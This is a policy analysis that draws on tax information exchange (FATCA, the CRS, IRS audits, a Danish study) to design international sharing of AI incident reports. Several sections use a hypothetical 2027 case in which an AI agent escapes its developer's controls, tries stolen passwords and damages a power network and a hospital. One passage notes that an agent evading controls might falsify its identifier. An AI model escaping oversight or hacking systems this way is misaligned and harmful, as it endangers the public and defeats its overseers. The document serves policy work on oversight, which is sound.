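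Checking a partner's safeguards before sharing information would also work well for AI incident reports, but governments would need new assessments. The Global Forum has assessed tax agencies, and a good result for Bulgaria's tax agency is no evidence that a Bulgarian AI regulator is secure. The new checks would also have to consider whether a government might protect a report from hackers but give it to its own intelligence service, which could use any weakness it revealed against the country that sent it. This risk matters less in tax, and an assessor cannot easily rule it out by reading laws and inspecting servers. It is the strongest reason for withholding technical detail from rivals, even in a network with good rules.

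The practice of suspending data exchange after a breach could be only partly copied for AI incident reports. When Switzerland stopped sending data to Bulgaria, some tax went unchecked for a while. If governments stopped sending AI warnings to a country, its hospitals and power companies might be left exposed to an attack that other countries knew about. A suspended partner should still get a short alert, without sensitive details, by telephone if necessary.

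### Protection for reports in the United States

California exempts reports of critical safety incidents, developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and whistleblowers' reports from its public records law, so journalists and competitors cannot obtain them through records requests. The state's yearly public summary must also leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

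Despite the exemption, the state can still pass a report to other officials, including federal ones, and the reporting section of the law does not prevent anyone from using the report in court. The exemption also binds only California, so a copy in Washington would fall under federal disclosure rules, and a copy in Berlin or Brussels under European ones.

Federal officials have so far considered legal protection for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, but not for AI developers. In November, the Super Intelligence Force discussed letting these operators report without fear of legal consequences. CNA did not report any adopted text, any instruction to agencies or how long any protection would last.

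On those terms, the New York hospital in the 2027 example might be able to report the attack without risk, but the company whose agent caused it would get no protection. The distinction is defensible because the hospital is a victim. However, the hospital could describe only the damage, and the developer has the logs that explain it.

Developers would also be less frank if a protection might lapse before a lawsuit reached court. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some surveillance law when they monitor their networks for threats, was due to expire in December 2026. Congress could avoid this problem by permanently protecting any report a company filed while the law was in force.

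### Candour and accountability

Banks rarely incriminate themselves when they report a customer's balance, but an AI developer's incident report may describe what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that the details most useful for preventing the next accident are also the ones a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want.

Suppose that, in the 2027 example, the company admits in its notice that engineers saw the agent trying out stolen passwords on Friday 26 February, four days before they established that it had escaped. The family of the patient who died then sues. The law could treat the notice in three ways:

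| Rule | What the family can use | Likely effect on later reports |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | The notice, the logs and the engineers' testimony | Lawyers remove the sentence about Friday |
| The notice is protected | The logs and the engineers' testimony | Companies lose little by being frank |
| The company is immune if it reports | Nothing | Reports are frank, but companies have less reason to prevent accidents |

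The best of these rules protects the notice but not the facts behind it. The family keeps its claim, and officials learn within hours what happened on Friday. The rule depends on the company preserving its logs, which the federal guidance of October 2026 already recommends. A company that lied in its notice or filed late should lose the protection.

If this rule keeps the notice secret, the family may not know to ask about Friday, or even that an AI agent was involved. The Philadelphia police did not know that an AI model had sent them a tip until Anthropic told them. So a law that protects reports should also require the company to tell the people it has harmed what happened to them, in a separate statement they can use in court.

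Some critics would prefer no protection at all, because the law can punish companies that leave things out. That works for facts that officials can check, but less well for near misses, which nobody outside the company may ever discover. The case for protection is therefore strongest for the near-miss file. It is weakest for the full report, because by then a home authority with proper powers can demand the logs and question staff without relying on the company's goodwill.

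Protection for a notice would do little if it ended at the border. An American company that knew its notice would reach the European Commission, which could fine it, would write the notice with that risk in mind. The agreement would therefore need its own limit on how notices can be used. The phrase "only for tax purposes" has no simple equivalent here, because the AI Office both helps contain incidents and gathers evidence for penalties, while tax offices use data to collect tax.

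A workable rule would let a receiving authority treat a forwarded notice as a tip but not as proof. The Commission could read about Friday's incident, open an inquiry and use its own powers to demand the company's records, but it could not base a fine on the notice. It would give up convenient evidence in return for learning about incidents that companies might otherwise describe in one carefully worded sentence.

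## What makes governments keep sending

Even when forwarding reports is lawful and secure, a home authority has to keep doing it, largely for the benefit of other governments. The tax network exists because the United States threatened foreign banks with a tax and the G20 governments pressed financial centres to join the OECD standard. For AI incidents, the United States, which made that threat, would become the main sender.

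### The threat behind FATCA

The 30% withholding tax falls on banks, but it also led governments to act. A bank that received $100 million a year in American interest and dividends stood to lose $30 million of it. Where secrecy laws stopped banks from reporting, only their governments could remove the obstacle, so the banks had a strong reason to lobby for an agreement.

The tax also discourages governments from leaving. Under the *Model 1A IGA Reciprocal, Preexisting TIEA or DTC*, either side may end the agreement by giving notice, and it ends on the first day of the month after a 12-month notice period. If France gave notice on 10 December 2026, the agreement would end on 1 January 2028. French banks would then return to the ordinary American rules and face the tax if they didn't report.

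The template sets penalties only for the partner country's side. If a French bank's serious failure goes unresolved for 18 months, the United States must treat the bank as nonparticipating. No matching penalty applies to an American bank that fails to report its French customers, or to the US government if it sends too little data. France could ask for consultations or leave the agreement, but leaving would expose its own banks to the tax.

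### How peer review works

The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) has no withholding tax, so it needed other incentives, one of which was a common timetable. According to the OECD, the Global Forum asked all its members except developing countries without a financial centre to start exchanging data in 2017 or 2018. A financial centre that reported its foreign customers while its rivals did not could have expected to lose deposits to them, so each had less to lose if they all started together.

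Reciprocity was another incentive, but it matters little to territories with no income tax, which have no use for the data. These territories joined mainly because larger countries wanted them to.

The G20 asked the Global Forum to check that members kept their promises. Its reviewers examine a country's laws first and then how well the system works in practice. The OECD published these results in December 2025:

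| What reviewers examine | Possible results | Latest results |
|---|---|---|
| National reporting laws and exchange agreements | In Place; In Place But Needs Improvement; Not In Place | 114 of 118 jurisdictions in the top two categories |
| Whether the tax authority makes banks comply and exchanges run smoothly | On Track; Partially Compliant; Non-Compliant | 63% of 108 jurisdictions On Track |

Of the four jurisdictions with the lowest legal result, two had fundamental gaps in their rules and two had no rules. "On Track" means only that a country appears to be heading towards effective enforcement. A second round of practical reviews began in 2023, with results due in 2026. In this round, experts from other participating countries visit the tax authority and meet people from the private sector.

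Nearly all of the 108 countries had adequate laws, but about 40 fell short in practice. Passing a reporting law is easier than checking whether domestic banks obey it. A government could likewise require AI developers to report incidents and then never question what they filed.

Reviewers can also ask the countries that receive the information whether they are satisfied with it. The OECD's *Enhanced monitoring report on the implementation of the standard on transparency* (2026) covers exchange on request, which has its own reviews. Fifty-three members submitted more than 800 comments on their partners, and 70% of the 405 that the Global Forum had analysed came from members satisfied with the exchange. An AI scheme would need similar comments, because only the receiving government knows whether an alert came early enough to use.

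### What a bad rating can cost

A rating matters most when another government attaches consequences to it. The European Union keeps a list of countries it considers uncooperative on tax, with an annex for those that have promised to improve. Belize was in that annex because of its 2023 rating on exchange of information on request. In April 2026 the Global Forum raised Belize's overall rating from "Partially Compliant" to "Largely Compliant", and in October EU finance ministers removed the country from the annex (Radio Télévision Caraibes' *Belize retiré de la liste fiscale de l'UE après l'examen de transparence* (2026)). Belize's prime minister had written to them in August to ask for the removal.

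This kind of pressure works on a small country that depends on foreign investors. It has not worked on the United States, which belongs to the Global Forum and has some of the world's largest financial markets but has never committed to the CRS.

### What the United States sends back

The United States promised its reciprocal FATCA partners that it would pursue equivalent exchange, but it agreed to report little more than individuals' deposit interest and some U.S.-source income.

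Suppose a French resident earns $40,000 in interest on $1 million in a New York bank. If the account is in her own name, the French tax authority should learn about the interest. If a company she owns holds the account, the United States does not have to send anything. A French bank, by contrast, would have to check whether an American owns a similar company and, if so, report her by name.

The Treasury has kept its promises best where it could act without Congress. A 2012 regulation extended the reporting of deposit interest beyond Canadian residents to individuals from every country with a suitable exchange agreement. The template also committed the United States to issue rules by January 2017 requiring banks to collect foreign customers' taxpayer numbers. The Treasury issued them that month but later gave banks more time to collect the numbers from existing customers.

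From 2013, the Obama administration's budgets asked Congress for the power to make banks report foreign customers' balances and more of their income, but Congress never passed such a law. In 2021 it passed a law that required many companies to tell the Treasury who owned them. The Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States in March 2025, so that law no longer offers a way to find the French owner of an American company.

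### Why the United States stays outside the OECD standard

The US government says it already exchanges information automatically through its FATCA agreements, which commit it to seek equivalent exchange. It also has a practical reason not to join the CRS, which ignores citizenship and so would add a second system without replacing FATCA.

American banks object to sending more data. The Florida and Texas bankers' associations sued to stop the 2012 regulation, arguing that foreign customers would withdraw their deposits. They also said some customers feared their details would reach criminals or corrupt officials at home. A federal judge upheld the rule in 2014, and an appeals court later ruled that the associations could not bring the case. The theft of data from Bulgaria's tax agency shows the privacy concern was reasonable, although the Treasury could choose not to send data to countries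 with poor safeguards.

Critics say the United States demands transparency from other countries while profiting from secrecy at home. The European Parliament complained in 2018 that the agreements lacked reciprocity. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, put the United States first in its 2025 ranking of countries that help people hide their finances.

The critics are right about the incentives, since the United States gets its partners' data whether or not Congress acts. This does not prove that the Treasury made its promise in bad faith. But the promise depended on Congress, which had not made it, and it had no deadline for equivalence and no penalty for failure. An AI agreement should not depend on such a promise.

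### The United States as the main sender

American developers released 59 notable AI models in 2025 and British developers released one, according to the Stanford figures that Lee and Hedlin cite in Delo. Other countries would mainly want information about AI incidents from the United States, whereas under FATCA the United States mainly wanted information from them.

The United States' FATCA record is the best evidence of how it might behave as a sender of AI incident reports. It largely sent what American law already allowed it to collect. For AI incidents that would be very little, because no federal law requires developers to report them. The record is also somewhat encouraging, because if Congress required reports for its own reasons, sending copies abroad would cost little and impose no new duty on companies.

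Domestic pressure for such a law is growing. CNA reports that the administration faces mounting pressure over AI agents that hack without human authorisation. There was never comparable public demand for American banks to report their foreign customers.

The United States could gain four things from taking part:

- **Access to foreign markets with less paperwork.** American developers could stop filing separately with each government that accepted the forwarded report. At present that means only the EU.
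- **Warnings from places where harm occurs.** A foreign victim may notice a problem before the developer does, as Hugging Face, a victim in another company's test, did in July.
- **Help with evaluation.** The British government has a much larger budget for testing AI models and could help American officials work out what went wrong.
- **Reports from other countries' developers.** These would be few at first, unless China took part.

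Early warnings are probably the most valuable of these. In the 2027 example, the American company establishes on Tuesday morning that its agent has damaged a German electricity network. Suppose the network's operator had noticed strange logins on Sunday evening and told its government. If that warning had reached the company through Washington on Monday morning, the engineers would have had an extra day to find the agent, perhaps before it reached the New York hospital.

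But the United States could get much of this without sending anything back. A German operator under attack wants the developer to stop the agent, so it would probably raise the alarm anyway. British testers also have their own reasons to share a dangerous finding with the company that can fix it. Washington therefore has little reason to fear being left out, even though these benefits are a reason to join.

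### Whether any partner has leverage like withholding

The EU comes closest, because of its large market and fines. It could copy FATCA's structure by requiring every American developer to report to it directly, then waiving the requirement once the United States reliably forwarded the reports.

The offer would be worth much less to AI developers than the FATCA waiver was to banks. The waiver freed banks from a legal conflict and a large yearly loss, whereas a developer can generally report to the AI Office lawfully, using some of its lawyers' and engineers' time. Developers would save little if Washington forwarded their reports, so they would not lobby very hard for it. The EU's power over companies is therefore a poor way to make the American government send reports.

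Some countries control supplies that American developers need even more than the European market. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. In theory, cutting off these supplies could hurt more than a 30% tax. But the Dutch and Taiwanese governments would damage their own leading companies by doing so, and Taiwan relies on American military support, so neither government is likely to take that risk over incident reports.

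The United States could also retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. Under FATCA, the United States could impose withholding with little fear of a comparable response, but no partner would have that advantage over the United States today.

China is a partial exception because it has its own frontier developers. The two governments have agreed to set up an incident channel, and each could withhold warnings if the other did. That would be real reciprocity, but the threat has limited value because withholding warnings would leave both countries less safe.

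Peer review could add some pressure. Reviewers could take public incidents and ask every partner when it had heard about them. A table showing that Washington had forwarded three out of ten reports would embarrass officials and help members of Congress who wanted it to do better. However, the United States has ignored similar pressure over the CRS for a decade.

### The American centre for testing AI

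The three bills before Congress would send incident reports to the Commerce Department. The department's existing AI center is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests AI models for safety and capabilities. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and one of the bills lists it as the recipient under that name.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press report from November 2026, puts the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Even on Lee and Hedlin's higher figure, the United States, which has most of the leading developers, spends far less on testing than Britain does.

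Forwarding reports would not need a large budget. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one desk staffed at all times takes at least five people, allowing for leave. Two desks would take ten. If each person cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, the service would cost $2.5 million, a quarter of the lower figure for the centre's budget. Questioning a developer would be harder, because the centre would need the legal power to demand the company's logs and staff who could read them.

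Foreign officials also need to know whom to call, and the centre's director changed three times in four months. The centre hired a director in April and lost him within days. The Associated Press reported that the administration had dismissed him. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, who heads NIST, the centre's parent agency, became acting director (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent head in November.

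It is also unclear who controls the centre. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reports that in about April the Commerce Secretary invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

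Cairncross has since left the post. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the Super Intelligence Force, is filling it until the Senate confirms a successor (MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*). If the joint management continues, the head of American intelligence now helps run the centre, and a foreign government might hesitate to send the centre details of a weakness in its power network.

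Critics told the Associated Press that political control could lead officials to alter or suppress findings the industry disliked. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both effects are possible, and a White House office might also clear an urgent warning to another government faster than a small unit in the Commerce Department.

A more concrete reason for concern is that the centre stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The centre faced no legal penalty, because nothing required it to publish. A duty to forward reports would need to be in law, with a deadline, so that officials could not let it lapse in the same way.

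Congress has taken a first step towards making the centre more stable. On 25 June the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorising money allows Congress to provide it later but does not guarantee that it will.

The administration is relying more on the companies. The signers of the White House accord have promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent board to judge their compliance should meet by 31 January 2027 (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026). Better audits might uncover more incidents, but the accord does not require the companies to report them, and foreign governments would still need an American official who is obliged to pass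 them on.

### The British and European bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute has the money and technical expertise that the American centre lacks, but it cannot legally require a developer to report an incident. It also has few developers to supervise. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American, so an agreement would have to specify its home country. Britain would be more useful as a partner that analysed other countries' reports than as a home authority.

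The EU's AI Office has the legal powers that the other two lack. It is part of the European Commission, so it is not independent of politicians either. But the AI Act sets out its main duties, and the Commission cannot drop them without new legislation.

An American home authority would need the AI Office's legal powers and technical staff like the British institute's, and in December 2026 it had neither. The AI Office could start forwarding reports from European developers sooner, but most governments are waiting for reports from American ones.

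### When the reports stop

CRS files are due by 30 September, so a tax authority knows on 1 October if a partner's file is missing. It can still request information on particular taxpayers and may be able to collect unpaid tax even years later.

AI incidents don't happen on a schedule, so silence could mean that nothing has happened or that the home authority has stopped sending reports. Suppose the American agency quietly stops forwarding reports on 1 February 2027, four weeks before the incident in the example. If the EU has given up direct reports, the AI Office hears nothing on 4 March. German officials can see the damage to the network but don't know that an AI agent caused it or whom to ask.

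A simple fix is for every home authority to send each partner a message every Monday, even when it has nothing to report. When the message due on 8 February did not arrive, the AI Office would know that something was wrong, 22 days before the incident. Officials could phone Washington and, if they got no good answer, tell American developers to file directly.

This only works if the EU has kept its own reporting law. Governments that accept forwarded reports should therefore suspend their direct filing rules instead of repealing them, and the rules should come back into force automatically when a link fails. A 12-month notice period like FATCA's would also give partners time to prepare if a government left openly.

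Countries without an AI law would have no right to demand a report from the company. In the example, Japan and Singapore receive only a short alert, and they would lose it. They could ask the EU to pass on what it had learned directly, if the agreement allowed this. Otherwise they would have to wait for the company, a victim or a journalist to make the incident public.

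## Whether tax authorities could use what they received

Foreign governments and banks have met their obligations under FATCA. For 2016 to 2019, they sent the IRS about 34 million records on American customers, 87% of them from Model 1 countries, according to *Additional Actions Are Needed to Address Non-Filing and Non-Reporting Compliance* (2022), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. The audit found that the IRS could not reliably use much of the data and collected little tax with it. By contrast, economists who studied Danish tax records found that automatic exchange had closed most of Denmark's offshore tax gap.

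### Pairing two records of one account

When an American has enough money abroad, the foreign bank reports the account, and the customer must list it on Form 8938, filed with the yearly tax return. If the bank reports an account that the customer left out, the IRS has a reason to investigate. To find such cases by computer, the IRS needs an identifier that appears on both records, and the US taxpayer number was meant to serve that purpose.

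TIGTA counted a number as valid if it appeared in the Social Security database:

| Year of the data | Records received | No number | Invalid number | Valid number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 6.9 million | 9% | 46% | 45% |
| 2017 | 10.1 million | 16% | 45% | 39% |
| 2018 | 8.9 million | 2% | 51% | 48% |
| 2019 | 8.3 million | 1% | 52% | 48% |

Banks almost stopped leaving the taxpayer identification number blank, but most of the numbers that replaced the blanks were invalid. A file check can force a bank to fill in the field without making the entry correct.

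The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the causes in *Foreign Asset Reporting* (2019). Some customers gave banks a number with too few digits. Others refused to give one, or had left the United States as small children and never had one. A person abroad who applies for a Social Security number can wait three to six months for the card, compared with about two weeks in the United States.

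The home authority can do little about incorrect U.S. taxpayer numbers. French officials can see that a number has nine digits but presumably cannot look it up in an American database. The IRS finds the error only months later. TIGTA found that the IRS had notified foreign authorities of errors but had taken no other action against the banks responsible.

Without the number, the IRS has to rely on names, addresses and dates of birth, which banks and taxpayers may record differently. Taxpayers can also give their bank's identification number on Form 8938, but this is optional, and fewer than 3% of the forms for 2016 to 2019 included it.

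Records failed for other reasons too. Of the 37 million records the IRS had received by May 2021, 45% failed at least one check, and 10.3 million of those remained unresolved. The IRS said 3.6 million of the unresolved records, such as duplicates, needed no correction. Banks had fixed some of the others by sending new records, which the system did not link to the old ones. The IRS could not give TIGTA accurate account balances because some records had misplaced decimal points or currency conversion errors.

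The IRS also had trouble with its own records. GAO found that one of the main IRS databases left out Forms 8938 filed on paper, while another did not store the account details. A researcher had to combine five tables without instructions. By December 2019 the IRS had put paper and electronic forms in one place.

### The repeated relief for missing numbers

The IRS has never strictly enforced the rule on taxpayer numbers for older accounts at Model 1 banks. Covington's *Treasury and IRS Extend Olive Branch to Reporting Model 1 FFIs* (2023) covers the early history, and the IRS's *Extension of Temporary Relief for Foreign Financial Institutions* (2024) contains the latest terms of the relief.

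| Year of the data | What the IRS accepted when an older account had no US number |
|---|---|
| Before 2017 | The customer's date of birth, if the bank had it |
| 2017 to 2019 | The date of birth, a yearly request to the customer and a search of the bank's electronic records |
| 2020 | No general relief, but the IRS would consider the circumstances, and banks could enter a code for the reason |
| 2022 to 2024 | The conditions of 2017 to 2019, with the code now compulsory |
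| 2025 to 2027 | The same, plus the customer's city and country, and any foreign taxpayer number in the bank's electronic records |

The records for 2027 are due in September 2028, 18 years after Congress passed FATCA. The IRS says it needs codes from more years before it can decide what to do, and that any permanent relief would probably cover fewer accounts.

The bank's home government must also encourage Americans to supply their numbers and act against banks that the IRS identifies. Inland Revenue, New Zealand's tax authority, passed the terms on to local banks in *Extension of temporary relief to report US TINs*, which explained that the extension would not affect the reports due on 30 June 2025. This is useful in any home filing system, because the reporter gets the foreign rule from an office it already deals with.

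The IRS's leniency is understandable because its only direct sanction, removing a bank's compliant status, is too severe for a customer's missing taxpayer number. With no smaller penalty available, the IRS kept extending the deadline. An AI agreement would need modest penalties for incomplete reports, or officials would face the same choice between an extreme penalty and none.

### What the IRS spent and collected

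When Congress passed FATCA, its tax staff expected the law to raise $8.7 billion by 2020. The IRS had spent nearly $380 million when TIGTA's *Despite Spending Nearly $380 Million, the Internal Revenue Service Is Still Not* (2018) found it unprepared to enforce the law. In 2016 the IRS planned 31 capabilities for using the data, but it delivered only seven before dropping the plan, citing a lack of funds.

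The IRS then relied on two smaller campaigns, one aimed at taxpayers and one at foreign banks. By the 2022 audit, it had sent 847 letters through these campaigns and collected no tax or penalties from them. Other examinations had produced $14 million in penalties, against costs of $574 million.

TIGTA's *The IRS Has Not Successfully Addressed the Highest Balance Foreign Account Tax* (2026) follows the campaign against taxpayers with very large accounts, using cases from 2019 to 2021:

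| Stage | Taxpayers |
|---|---|
| Flagged for possible noncompliance | 1,609 |
| Dropped because of bad data, such as an invalid taxpayer number | 447 |
| Had reported the account on another form | 757 |
| Appeared not to have complied | 405 |
| Referred for possible examination | 164 |
| Examined | 12 |
| Charged extra tax or penalties | 5 |

Those five owed $39.7 million in tax and $80,000 in penalties. The IRS sent letters to the 241 people it had not referred, and 34 of them amended their returns, adding almost $1.4 million. The campaign therefore brought in about $41 million, while total spending on FATCA had reached $683 million by 2024.

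TIGTA wanted the IRS to impose the $10,000 fine the law allows on each of the 393 people it had not examined. The IRS replied that it had to look at each case first, and its data partly support that position. Three of the 405 taxpayers accounted for nearly $6 trillion of the $6.2 trillion that the group supposedly held abroad. Nobody keeps about $2 trillion in a foreign account, so these figures are presumably errors such as misplaced decimal points. Almost half of the people first flagged had done nothing wrong. Still, the IRS could have written to the rest to ask for an explanation, and it sent only 16 letters that required an answer.

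The $41 million is a poor measure of the whole programme. IRS officials say that examiners and criminal investigators throughout the agency use FATCA data, but they could not give TIGTA supporting figures and rejected its recommendation to measure more. The IRS replied that TIGTA "fails to consider fundamental aspects" of its enforcement work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Watchdog Slams IRS Effort on Foreign-Asset Reporting Scofflaws*. The 30% withholding tax also brought in over $4 billion between 2014 and 2022, about six times what the IRS spent, but that money came from institutions that had not complied, and collecting it was never the aim.

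Some uses of the reports do not require matching. IRS researchers added them up for 2017 and estimated that Americans held $3.7 trillion abroad, $2 trillion of it in countries known for tax evasion. The estimate was preliminary, and the misplaced decimal points are a reason for caution, but the IRS still has no reliable figure for the tax it loses offshore.

Charles Rettig, then the IRS commissioner, said that without money for enforcement "you're just building a bigger haystack", according to RSM's *Treasury report highlights FATCA failures*. The shortage has since worsened, with the division that runs FATCA losing 742 revenue agents in fiscal year 2025. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* reports that enforcement fell across the agency that year.

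### Costs for banks and refused accounts

Banks had to rebuild their computer systems to collect taxpayer numbers, and many now run FATCA and the CRS side by side. GAO interviewed banking associations, tax advisers and more than 20 Americans in Canada, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In four of the five countries, interviewees described banks that had closed Americans' accounts or refused to open them. One interviewee lost every account, including business accounts, and had to find a local resident to co-sign a new one. Another said banks in his country would accept Americans with more than $500,000.

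Some institutions turned Americans away because checking and reporting an American customer costs about the same whether she has a fortune or only a salary account, and a mistake could bring a penalty. Smaller institutions were more likely to do this. Some interviewees also said that foreign companies and charities avoided promoting Americans to jobs with control over the organisation's accounts, because the employee might have to report those accounts.

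GAO warned that its interviews do not represent Americans abroad in general. It also reported that approved renunciations of US citizenship rose from 1,601 in 2011 to 4,449 in 2016, and that interviewees in all five countries named FATCA as a reason for some of them. The figures do not show how many people would have renounced without FATCA.

The relief for 2025 to 2027 includes a mild request that partner governments encourage banks not to discriminate against Americans who supply their taxpayer identification numbers. The request does nothing for Americans who don't have one.

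Many American taxpayers also still report their foreign accounts twice at home. In 2015 and 2016, close to 75% of those who filed Form 8938 also sent a separate form on their foreign accounts to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which belongs to the same Treasury Department as the IRS. GAO asked Congress in 2019 to remove the overlap, but found in February 2026 that Congress had not done so. The IRS collects the data for tax and the network collects it for fighting crime, and the law limits how they may share it.

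A developer could respond to reporting costs as the banks did, by leaving countries where the paperwork cost more than the business was worth. This would mainly be a risk for small countries that insisted on direct filing, and accepting forwarded reports instead would remove most of it.

### What changed in Denmark

The best evidence that automatic exchange works comes from Denmark. In *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange*, Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2024) linked all 300,000 reports that the Danish authorities had received on foreign accounts to data on the income, wealth and bank transfers of about five million adults, and looked for three kinds of change.

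People could respond to automatic exchange by bringing hidden money home. The researchers compared transfers that Danes received from their own accounts in tax havens with other transfers from the same havens, which people had no reason to change because of exchange. From 2013, transfers from people's own accounts grew much faster. When owners brought money home, the wealth on their tax returns rose by the same amount, so they had probably been hiding it.

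People could also leave the money abroad and start declaring it. The number of taxpayers who reported foreign financial income roughly tripled around 2016 and 2017, when exchange began. Countries joined in different years, and for each group of taxpayers the jump came in the year data on their accounts first arrived. Others responded after the tax authority wrote to them that it had received a report about them. Most had small foreign incomes, so the extra revenue was modest.

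Finally, the tax authority could catch people who did neither. Working with the researchers, it chose 500 taxpayers to audit at random from those whose foreign banks had reported at least 5,000 kroner (about €670) more in interest and dividends than the taxpayers had declared. The audits gave an estimate of how much evasion such checks could uncover.

Together the three effects closed about two-thirds of Denmark's offshore tax gap, the tax it loses on wealth hidden abroad. The working paper, *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2024), puts the figure at about 70%. Money brought back to Denmark accounted for the largest share of the reduction.

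That money began to move in 2013, when the G20 endorsed automatic exchange, several years before the first files arrived. Much of the benefit therefore came from people who expected to be caught. Their expectation was reasonable, since Danish officials could link a foreign report to a taxpayer and did send letters. It is harder to know whether the threat would have kept working if the files had proved unreadable.

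Evaders can also move money elsewhere. Johannesen and Zucman found in 2014 that earlier treaties for exchange on request mostly led evaders to shift deposits to havens without such a treaty. The CRS leaves fewer places to go, but the United States is still outside it. The Danish study's records of transfers into Denmark would not show money moved from Zurich to New York.

Boas and colleagues think developing countries with less capacity to process the reports may gain less. Cross-border exchange remains less effective than reporting by banks and employers inside Denmark.

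The OECD's claims are larger and less precise. It credits the wider campaign for tax transparency with well over €100 billion in extra revenue since 2009, but that sum includes voluntary disclosure programmes and offshore investigations, some of them older than automatic exchange. The United States ran five disclosure programmes between 2003 and 2018, and the first ones began before FATCA existed. The total therefore doesn't isolate the effect of automatic exchange. The Danish study is a better guide to that effect because it estimates what would have happened without exchange, but it covers only one small, well-organised country.

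The Danish and American findings are compatible. TIGTA counted what the IRS collected from people it pursued, while the Danish study also counted people who changed their behaviour before anyone contacted them. FATCA may have had a similar effect on Americans, but the IRS has not measured it.

### What an AI incident report could be matched with

Tax officials compare two accounts of the same money from people with different interests. The nearest equivalent for an AI incident is to compare the developer's report with one from the victim, such as a hospital, a website owner or a network operator:

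| | A victim has reported | No victim has reported |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has reported | Officials can compare the two accounts | Officials can warn a victim who may not know |
| The developer has not reported | Officials can ask developers to search their logs | Nobody in government knows |

The Philadelphia murder tip belongs in the top right, because a report giving the website and the time would have let the police find the tip in their spam filter. The Hugging Face break-in began in the bottom left, because the victim disclosed it first.

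No single field would identify an event the way a taxpayer number identifies a taxpayer. Officials could search by time, by the address of the affected system, and by the network addresses and accounts that the agent used. Each of these might match several events, but together they would usually match only one. An identifier that every agent carried would be better, but an agent that was evading its controls might drop or falsify it. The FATCA table also shows how often a required field contains a useless number.

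Many victims could do this first comparison themselves. A hospital's IT staff, for example, can check whether their logs show an intrusion at the reported time. Working out why the developer's controls failed takes specialists who understand how the model was trained and tested, and few governments have them. A country without them would get more use from a sentence on how to recognise the agent than from a complete technical file. Under a forwarding system, the home authority could write that sentence for all recipients.

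### When the reporter describes its own failure

Deterrence in the tax systems depends on reporting by banks, which have little reason to protect their customers. A customer knows that her bank will report the account whatever she does, so hiding the income is risky. A developer reporting its own incident is in the customer's position, and its report is more like Form 8938, which taxpayers file themselves, than the bank's file.

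IRS data suggested that more than 330,000 people with over $50,000 abroad failed to file that form between 2016 and 2019. Some of these cases were probably data errors, and some people may have had a good excuse. But the IRS knew about them only because banks had reported them. Bank reports also helped in Denmark, where honest reporting by taxpayers jumped when the tax authority began receiving them.

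A developer that stays silent about an incident could still be exposed by victims, whistleblowers or outside researchers, and its decision may also depend on the size of the penalty. If it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that anyone will find out, California's maximum penalty of $1 million becomes an expected penalty of $100,000. The EU could seek $300 million from a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, which becomes an expected penalty of $30 million. Only the second sum is likely to influence a company of that size, though the company would also worry about its reputation.

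Governments could raise the chance of discovering unreported incidents by requiring other companies to report them. A cloud provider can see unusual traffic leaving a customer's test, and an outside auditor may read the logs. Either could file a short notice with the home authority, which would compare it with the developer's own report. The developer pays these firms, just as customers pay banks, so the duty would need its own penalty. It would also produce false alarms, because a cloud provider often cannot tell an escaped agent from an authorised test.

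Deterrence also works differently for AI incidents than for tax evasion. A tax evader can escape the risk by declaring the money, but a developer cannot undo an accident, and some accidents will happen however careful it is. A reporting duty can therefore deter concealment and, less directly, carelessness that a company would not want to explain.

### Millions of records and a handful of reports

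By 2020 the IRS had spent about $15 for each FATCA record received. At that price computers have to do nearly all the reading, so a missing number can make a record worthless. An AI authority that spent $2.5 million a year on a duty desk and received 20 serious reports would spend $125,000 on each. Its staff could read every report in full, notice an absurd figure and phone the developer the same day.

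Some of FATCA's problems would be easy to fix for AI incidents because there would be few reports. In 2018 the IRS rejected checking every taxpayer number on arrival as too expensive, but an AI authority could check every field before accepting a report. It could also issue an incident number at that point and put it on every later message, including those it forwarded abroad. The IRS depended on account holders to supply their taxpayer numbers, but the AI authority would issue the incident number itself, so it could not be missing.

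Each unusable report matters more when there are few reports. With 56% of taxpayer numbers missing or invalid, the IRS still had 15 million records that it could link to a person. If 56% of 20 incident reports were unusable, about nine would be left, and the lost ones might include the only warning about a particular weakness. Officials also could not find a trend in nine reports, or tell whether a fall from nine to six meant that models were safer or that more incidents were going unreported.

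Files on near misses would be closer in volume to tax data, so computers would have to sort them. The problems seen in tax reporting could then return, with developers choosing the vaguest category or filling compulsory fields with anything the software accepted. The authority would need to compare a sample of entries with the developer's own logs, much as the Danish auditors compared bank reports with tax returns. It should also record what it did with each file. The IRS still does not do this well enough to determine what FATCA has achieved.
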